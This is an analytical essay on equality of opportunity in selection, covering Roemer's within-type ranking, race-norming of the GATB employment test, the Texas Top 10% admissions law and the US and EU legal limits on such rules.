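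A policy that ignores race can do much less for black workers than one that accounts for it. Roemer and Trannoy report Betts and Roemer's estimates of the share of black workers who would reach the top 40% of wages under different ways of funding American schools. The share would be 15% with equal spending on every pupil, 18% if the state chose spending to equalise opportunity between types defined by parents' education, and almost 36% if it defined the types by race. Under the race-based policy, the state would spend about 18 times as much on each black pupil as on each white one, which Roemer and Trannoy admit is politically unrealistic.

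They present the gap between 18% and 36% as evidence that helping pupils according to social class does little about racial disadvantage. But the two policies differ in two ways. Under the policy that reached 18%, race was used neither to set spending per pupil nor to judge the results. A government could instead distribute money by parents' education but choose the amounts by their effect on black and white workers' wages. This might raise the share above 18%, and it would give a better measure of what is lost by using a race-blind rule.

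### One institution or a whole society

A bank or a college controls only a small part of anyone's life, and Roemer's principle may require different things of a single institution than of a government. Calsamiglia (2009), in *Decentralizing Equality of Opportunity*, separates the global problem from the local ones. Equality of opportunity holds globally if people's well-being doesn't depend on irrelevant characteristics they didn't choose, but policymakers deal with one area of life at a time. Calsamiglia shows that they can achieve the global aim if each controls for effort in their own area, even though the global aim doesn't require this. Under some conditions, equal rewards for effort in each area are also necessary.

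In an invented example, Jack and Jill each have 10 units of effort to divide between study and work. A unit of work earns either of them 1. A unit of study earns Jack 1 but Jill only 0.5, because her school was worse. A planner who expected Jill to divide her effort equally could leave the school alone and have employers pay her 1.5 per unit of work. She would then get 2.5 from study and 7.5 from work, for the same total of 10 as Jack. But she would get 5 if she only studied and 15 if she only worked. If the school instead made each unit of her study worth 1, and work still paid 1, she would get 10 however she divided her effort. Neither the school nor the employer would need to know what the other was doing.

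Calsamiglia concludes that most affirmative action policies may not contribute to equality of opportunity. Whether this counts against selecting people by percentile depends on how we measure effort. A college that admits one student for 10 hours of study and another for 20 rewards effort unequally if we measure it in hours. Roemer thinks effort should be measured by rank within a type, and by that measure, admitting the same share of each type from the top rewards effort equally.

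Percentiles also have a practical advantage over a fixed bonus when several institutions try to correct the same disadvantage. Suppose better schools closed the 10-point gap between A and B, and the two types' scores had the same distribution. Ranking within types would then select the same people as a single cut-off, but a college that still gave A a 10-point bonus would favour A with no gap left to correct.

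An institution can also try on its own to level people's starting points. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, describe an Indian charity, ARMMAN, that can make only a limited number of weekly calls to new mothers in its health programme. It gives priority to the mothers who engage least, to equalise engagement across demographic groups. Boehmer and Kreisel call this equality of outcome and use "equality of opportunity" for treating everyone the same, so their terms don't match Roemer's. They also don't consider whether people are responsible for their poor starting points.

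A single institution can fail to achieve even this simpler aim. Boehmer and Kreisel prove that when it must give away a set of indivisible items, sometimes no allocation leaves everyone without grounds for envy, even if each person ignores one item in anyone else's share. They therefore propose a weaker standard, which the institution can meet by letting the people who start with least choose first and having others join in once those already choosing have caught up with them.

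Besides what an institution can correct, there is the question of whether it should look to the past or the future. Arif Khan and colleagues classify conceptions of equal opportunity this way:

| | Looks back | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fair contests | Formal: reward past performance | Formal-plus: predict future performance accurately |
| Fair life chances | Luck egalitarian: correct for past bad luck | Rawlsian: give equally talented people equal future prospects |

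The luck egalitarian entry describes the two-step admission procedure well, since that procedure adjusts applicants' scores and does nothing further. The entry fits Roemer's own work less well. When he and Betts calculated how to fund schools, they judged each policy by the wages pupils would earn as adults. A college that used Roemer's objective function, with course performance as the outcome, could have good reason to pay for extra tutoring for students from A.

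Correcting only for the past can leave the cause of the disadvantage in place. Arif Khan and colleagues imagine an investment bank that gives women smaller portfolios, fewer responsibilities and slower promotions. When a senior job opens, men win it because they have better records. Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering", because the discrimination now looks like a difference in qualifications. Ranking women against women would let some of them win the senior job. But if the bank gave those women smaller portfolios again, they would be behind at the next promotion.

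Support after selection can make a large difference. Roemer and Trannoy describe a study of the Promise Academy, a charter school in Harlem that had to choose pupils by lottery when too many applied. The economists Dobbie and Fryer compared children who won the lottery with those who lost. The effect of attending the middle school was large enough to close the gap between black and white pupils in mathematics and nearly halve it in English. Community services outside the school made no detectable difference to achievement. Roemer and Trannoy say it remains unclear whether similar schools would succeed across the country, or what they would cost. Selection by lottery did not depend on applicants' effort, and the improvement came from what the school did after the children arrived.

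## Rules that already rank people within groups

American employment offices were ranking job applicants within racial groups about a decade before Roemer published his theory, and Texas has guaranteed university admission to the top students of every high school since 1998. Officials and legislators adopted these schemes to limit racial imbalance, not to apply Roemer's ideas, and gave little weight to how hard people had tried. But both schemes rank people within groups, so they show how such a rule works in practice.

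### Percentile scores by race

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, helps state job centres match applicants to employers. By 1980 it had concluded from its research that its General Aptitude Test Battery could predict performance in virtually every job. But Gottfredson's critical 1994 account, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, reports that black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. If job centres had referred the highest scorers, employers would have seen few black or Hispanic applicants. An employer whose test had that effect could lose in court unless it proved that the test was related to the job.

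The Service therefore replaced raw scores with percentiles. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, part of a 1989 report by a National Research Council committee, explains the steps. A job centre combined each applicant's results into five scores, one for each family of jobs. It then converted each score to a percentile between 1 and 100, using a table for the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or "other"). Staff referred people to employers in order of these percentiles, and employers didn't see which group anyone belonged to.

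Gottfredson reports that, for many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. In another job family, a black applicant needed a raw score of 283 to reach the 70th percentile and a white applicant needed 327.

In Roemer's terms, the scheme had three types and race was the only circumstance, so it did not distinguish between rich and poor families within each group.

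The Department of Justice threatened to sue the Service for discriminating against white applicants. In 1986 the two agreed that the Service would stop expanding the scheme until a committee of outside experts had examined it.

### What the committee found

The committee estimated that the test's correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance averaged about 0.3, and was between 0.2 and 0.4 for about 90% of the jobs studied. A correlation of 0.3 is weak, so people at the 16th percentile on the test should average about the 38th percentile for performance.

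To show who bears the cost of the errors, the committee used a study of 136 carpenters who already had jobs. They took the test, their supervisors rated them, and the analysis split each measure at an arbitrary point:

| | White | Black |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good worker, passed test | 60 | 8 |
| Good worker, failed test | 11 | 8 |
| Poor worker, passed test | 9 | 5 |
| Poor worker, failed test | 11 | 24 |
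| All carpenters | 91 | 45 |

Among the good workers, 85% of the white carpenters and 50% of the black carpenters passed the test. Among the poor workers, 45% of the white carpenters and 17% of the black carpenters passed. The test therefore fails equalized odds, and both gaps favour white carpenters.

It also fails predictive value parity, but in the opposite direction. Of those who passed, 87% of the white carpenters were good workers, compared with 62% of the black ones. An employer who relied on a pass would have overestimated the black carpenters. (These are small numbers, since the 50% is 8 people out of 16, and they assume that the supervisors rated everyone fairly.)

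The committee called the first standard performance fairness and the second predictive fairness. It knew that an imperfect test usually can't meet both. Psychologists had argued about this conflict for decades before the dispute over COMPAS. The committee favored performance fairness because it thought a test's inadequacies should not fall hardest on groups that discrimination had already harmed.

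It also worked out how large an adjustment this standard requires. Suppose that test scores and performance both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, that their correlation is r, and that a given score predicts the same performance in either group. If the groups' mean scores differ by m, their mean performance differs by only rm. Among people who perform equally well, mean scores then differ by

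m − r(rm) = (1 − r²)m.

Adding this amount to the lower group's scores gives equally good workers in both groups the same distribution of scores. When r is 0.3, the adjustment is 91% of the gap. Within-group percentiles in effect add 100% of the gap, so for a test this weak the two methods refer nearly the same people. The committee's standard would require adding only 36% of the gap if r were 0.8, and nothing if the test were perfect.

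The committee's argument therefore gets weaker as the test gets more accurate. If race is a circumstance, Roemer has the same reason to compare people within racial groups however accurate the test is, because he thinks nobody is responsible for their group's average. A bank with a very accurate predictor would need Roemer's argument rather than the committee's to justify ranking people within groups.

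### What the adjustment cost

The committee compared several rules, assuming that 20% of majority applicants get a referral, that the minority's mean score is 0.9 standard deviations lower, and that the test's correlation with performance within each group is only 0.2. (This was the average for the studies that reported results by race.)

| Referral rule | Correlation with performance | Minority applicants referred |
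|---|---:|---:|
| Raw score | 0.22 | 4% |
| Percentile within group | 0.20 | 20% |
| Score plus (1 − r²)m | 0.20 | 19% |

Choosing at random among everyone above a minimum score did worse, reducing the correlation to 0.13 or less while still referring minority applicants at a much lower rate. When the committee instead assumed that the test somewhat overpredicts black workers' performance, switching from raw scores to percentiles lowered the correlation from 0.23 to 0.18.

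Under the usual formula, the gain from selecting people by a test is proportional to this correlation. An employer who takes the top third of applicants would lose about 0.02 standard deviations of performance per hire under the first set of assumptions and 0.05 under the second. For the top twentieth, the losses would be about 0.04 and 0.10. The committee judged that using raw scores would exclude minority applicants to a degree far out of proportion to gains of this size. On its figures that seems right for most jobs, though Gottfredson argues that it understated the test's accuracy. If the test is more accurate, the adjustment would reduce performance by more.

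The committee was less happy with how the Service had carried out the scheme. The conversion tables came from samples of people who already had jobs, and applicants for a particular job could differ considerably from them. When the committee applied the tables to workers in 72 jobs, with a cut-off that accepted half of the non-minority workers, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%. So even a national agency with hundreds of studies had trouble finding the right population to rank people within.

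The Service had also let applicants see their percentiles without telling them that the tables differed by group, which the committee called deceptive. The committee proposed giving employers two numbers instead: the applicant's percentile within their group, with the group named, and the chance that the applicant would be a better-than-average worker. At a correlation of 0.3, a black applicant at the 84th percentile of their group and a white applicant at the 50th percentile of theirs would both have a 50% chance. Roemer would say the first applicant had done better, while an employer interested only in output would have no preference.

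Another proposal was to refer everyone who qualified on either the raw-score list or the percentile list. In the committee's example, an employer asks to see four people for two jobs. Ranking by raw score gives three white applicants and one black applicant, ranking by percentile gives one white applicant and three black ones, and the combined list has six names. This avoids a choice between the two rules only at the referral stage, since the employer still has to choose two of the six people.

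### From recommendation to ban

The committee recommended in 1989 that the adjustments continue, but Congress banned them two years later. According to Gottfredson, language based on the committee's idea of fairness had entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When the public noticed the language, the sponsors of the 1991 bill were already struggling to deny that they were introducing quotas, and they agreed to a ban. The resulting provision of the U.S. Code (2011) prohibits adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cut-offs, or acting to "otherwise alter the results", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

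Gottfredson mainly objects that the committee presented a political decision as a scientific one. The objection is partly fair, because statistics can show that good black workers fail the test more often than good white workers, but not that this matters more than the accuracy of the predictions. The committee did say, though, that psychometrics alone couldn't settle the question.

A stronger objection is that the test wrongly rejects good workers of every race who score low, as the committee itself stressed, but the adjustment helps only black and Hispanic applicants. Among black applicants, it mostly helps those with fairly high scores, because it moves them to the front of the queue. Roemer's reasons for ranking within types would still hold, since he isn't trying to correct errors in the test.

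### The top tenth of every school

In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against the use of race in admissions at the University of Texas law school, and public universities in the state stopped considering race. The share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students at the University of Texas at Austin, the most selective public campus, soon fell. In 1997 the legislature responded by guaranteeing students in the top 10% of their high-school class a place at any public university in the state. The law had support from both parties because rural districts stood to gain as well as urban ones, as *Top 10 Percent Plan Expands College Access Across Texas* (2025), a briefing from the advocacy group IDRA, points out.

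Here the school acts as the type and class rank as the effort percentile. The law makes the same share of each school's graduates eligible for automatic admission, which is statistical parity between schools. It departs from Roemer by letting students outside the top tenth get in through ordinary admissions, where those at strong schools have an advantage. It also makes students from rich and poor families in the same class compete on the same terms.

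In *Winners and Losers?*, Black, Denning and Rothstein (2022) studied both the students who gained access to Austin and those who lost it. The "pulled in" students were in the top tenth at schools that had sent few people to Austin. The "pushed out" students were just below the top tenth at schools that had sent many. They compared the change in each group's results after the law with the change among students it was unlikely to affect. Texas had no statewide record of class ranks from before the law, so they trained a model to estimate who would have been in the top tenth.

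NBER's *Results of Texas's Experiment in Increasing College Diversity* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, gives these estimates:

| Change in percentage points | Pulled in | Pushed out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attended Austin | +5.3 | −3.7 |
| Graduated from a four-year college in Texas | +3.7 | no significant fall |

The pulled-in students were also 3.9 percentage points more likely to graduate from Austin, which suggests that about three quarters of the extra students there finished their degrees. Black and colleagues found that pulled-in students who enrolled graduated at about the same rate as the average student on the campus. This is good evidence against the fear that students from weaker schools would be unable to keep up. They also earned more seven to nine years after high school, but that result depends more on estimation choices. In an earlier draft from 2019, Black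 and colleagues also reported that the law made these students less likely to earn a degree in science or engineering.

The pushed-out students mostly went to less selective public colleges, and their graduation rates and earnings did not measurably fall. Black and colleagues can't fully explain why gaining a place helped one group but losing one did not hurt the other. They suspect that students from advantaged schools have parents and mentors who make up for a less selective college. Some of the benefit may have come from students who would not otherwise have attended a public college in Texas, and the study can't separate the two effects.

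The pulled-in students had higher test scores than the pushed-out ones and had taken more advanced classes. The old system had been admitting fairly good students from well-connected schools ahead of very good students from schools that rarely sent anyone. In the earlier college example, by contrast, separate cut-offs replaced stronger applicants with weaker ones.

Other studies suggest that the law had limited reach. Work co-written by the economist Kalena Cortes found that the high schools that had always sent students to the Texas flagships still dominated enrolment there after 18 years. Daugherty, Martorell and McFarlin (2013) compared students just above and just below the cut-off in one urban district. Eligibility increased enrolment at the flagships, but mainly among students from high schools that already sent many students to college.

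These results are consistent with the estimates for pulled-in students, since only about five in a hundred of those students went to Austin because of the law. A guarantee doesn't help a student who never applies, and students at two schools with equal rights to places can still differ in the knowledge and money they need to use them.

Automatic admissions under the law eventually filled more than 80% of the places at Austin, and families at competitive suburban schools objected. The legislature let the campus cap the share at 75% starting in 2011. By 2018 the guarantee at Austin covered only the top 7% of each class.

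### Choosing an easier type

Many families can choose a high school, unlike parental education, which no student can choose. A student who would just miss the top tenth at a strong school might easily make it at a weaker one.

Cullen, Long and Reback (2013), in *Jockeying for position*, looked for this behaviour among Texas pupils moving from 8th to 10th grade in the three years before the law and the three after. They calculated the score needed to be in each school's top tenth from the first year's pupils only. Because these thresholds stayed fixed, any later change in the figures had to come from pupils choosing different schools.

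About a third of the pupils Cullen and colleagues modelled had another school nearby where they would have a much better chance of ranking in the top tenth. They estimate that the law led at least 5% of those who were also likely to apply to a flagship university to change their choice of school. The schools these pupils picked had a top-tenth threshold 19 percentile points lower and a poverty rate 22 points higher. Many stayed at the neighbourhood school instead of going to a selective one. Black pupils with the motive and the opportunity switched most often, at over 9%.

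Only about 140 students a year switched schools in this way in the districts studied, so the make-up of any school hardly changed. Cullen and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound, partly because they couldn't observe families who moved house before 8th grade. But the switching worked against the law's purpose. In a class of 300, only 30 students can be in the top tenth, so a newcomer who joins them pushes somebody out. That person usually belonged to a minority, whatever the newcomer's race, and on balance the switching slightly raised white students' share of the guaranteed places.

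Roemer says that no single member of a large type can noticeably change its distribution. But a year group in a school is small enough that one pupil can change another's result, even if not the overall distribution.

Some families changed schools to gain a few ranks, even though changing schools is hard. More people would presumably switch groups if it were easier. The committee that examined the aptitude test worried that some applicants would claim minority status at the job centre and not mention it at work. A lender that sorted people by postcode could expect some borrowers to give a relative's address.

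The obvious defence is to fix people's types before they have a reason to switch. Texas schools usually make transfer pupils wait before their rank counts, which deters last-minute moves. A university could go further and use the school an applicant attended at 11. Ambitious parents might then start planning sooner, but moving a family for a university place seven years away is much riskier.

### When everyone in a type works harder

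People can also respond to a ranking by changing how hard they work. Suppose everyone in a type raises their effort, from e to some higher level h(e), without anyone overtaking anyone else. The share of the type at or below h(e) is then the same as the share that was at or below e, so everyone's percentile stays the same. The same is true if everyone lowers their effort without changing the order.

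If everyone in type A of the earlier college example studied enough to gain 5 points on the test, the share of A selected would rise from 7% to 13% under a single cut-off but stay at 20% under separate cut-offs. A teacher who improved a whole class would therefore gain it no extra places under separate cut-offs.

Roemer would accept that the members of a type can't take credit for raising its distribution of effort. If they aren't to blame when the distribution is low, it is hard to see how they could. This position is consistent, but a community that has worked to improve its school might find it unsatisfying.

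Individual students still have a reason to study, because each can overtake others, and separate cut-offs may bring more students within reach of a place. Under the single cut-off, about 10% of A and 19% of B are refused but would get in with 5 more points, if nobody else changed. With separate cut-offs, the figure rises in A and falls slightly in B, to about 17% in both. But when they all study more, most of the extra work cancels out. This is harmless if they learn something useful, but the work is wasted if they only learn tricks for the test.

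Whether a group gains by improving as a whole depends on how often the ranks are updated. A Texas school ranks each class afresh, so a class that improves as a whole gains nothing. The Employment Service used fixed tables based on past workers. If every black applicant had trained for the test, all their percentiles would have risen until the Service revised the tables. A designer who wants to reward a group for improving could keep old tables for a few years, but people at the same percentile in the table would then no longer hold the same rank within their types.

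The value of Roemer's objective function falls when effort declines generally, while ranks within groups can stay the same. If every pupil in the country put in less effort and earned less as an adult, wages would fall at every percentile and the policy would score worse. A government can therefore notice the decline by looking at outcomes, but a college that admits students by rank cannot.

Some evidence suggests that the Texas law did not discourage effort. Eleanor Golightly found in 2019 that it raised high school attendance and graduation among students of widely differing ability. Competition for the last few places in the top tenth can't fully explain this, since many of these students had no chance of getting one. Publicity about college may have mattered more than the incentive to reach the top tenth.

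*On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, a 2019 paper by Heidari, Vedant Nanda and Krishna Gummadi, models people as copying others who have done well under a predictor if the reward seems worth the effort. It finds that different predictors can shift a group's qualifications in different directions. Copying makes sense when a predictor gives everyone with the same features the same result. If a lender ranked people within types and kept its rankings up to date, a borrower who copied a successful neighbour would gain much less once the other neighbours had done so too.

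People can also give up. In the lending simulation in *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), borrowers don't choose how hard to work, but groups that a lender keeps refusing gradually stop applying. A rule that accepts the same share of every type would at least ensure that some people of every type are accepted.

### What the law allows

In American employment law, the 1991 ban still rules out ranking job applicants by test score within racial groups or within sexes. Arguing that an algorithm's score isn't a "test" would probably not help an employer, because the next clause of the U.S. Code forbids making race or sex even a motivating factor in an employment practice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly prohibits discrimination by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, so a bank could not ordinarily set different thresholds for men and women.

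For universities, the main authority is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which held that the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina was unlawful. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, but it must treat the applicant as an individual. Ranking applicants within racial groups does not treat them as individuals, because the whole adjustment depends on group membership.

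Types based on schools or poverty are much safer legally, because the law doesn't protect them as it protects race. Roemer observes that American universities had often moved from using race to using socioeconomic disadvantage. The closest case to a percentile rule concerns Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, which set aside places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each local middle school. Some parents argued that the policy's real aim was to admit fewer Asian American pupils. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which left the policy in place but didn't settle the question for the rest of the country.

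The federal government has taken a stricter view. In July 2025 the Department of Justice warned organisations that receive federal money against choosing neutral-looking criteria, such as geography, as a substitute for race. The guidance isn't binding, but it creates a problem for anyone who follows Roemer's method of judging a policy by its results for each type. A college that never looks at an applicant's race could still risk a lawsuit if its records showed that it had compared several rules and picked the one with the best racial balance. Choosing the rule by its results for poor applicants would be safer.

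European Union law gives employers a little more freedom. The Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that an employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, if it considers each candidate individually. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. Ranking within each sex would often select the person with the lower score, so an employer would have to persuade a court that equal rank means equal qualification. Roemer makes a similar claim, but the Court's cases compare candidates' actual qualifications. In 2011 the Court also ruled that insurers can't use sex to set premiums.

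The EU's equality directives cover ethnic origin in education and services as well as in work, and they let member states take positive action to make up for disadvantage. They don't list poverty or schooling as protected characteristics, so an employer or a college could define types by either, although it would need a good justification if the rule put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. The AI Act of 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. This helps a designer check results by type, but it does not authorise a different cut-off for each ethnic group.
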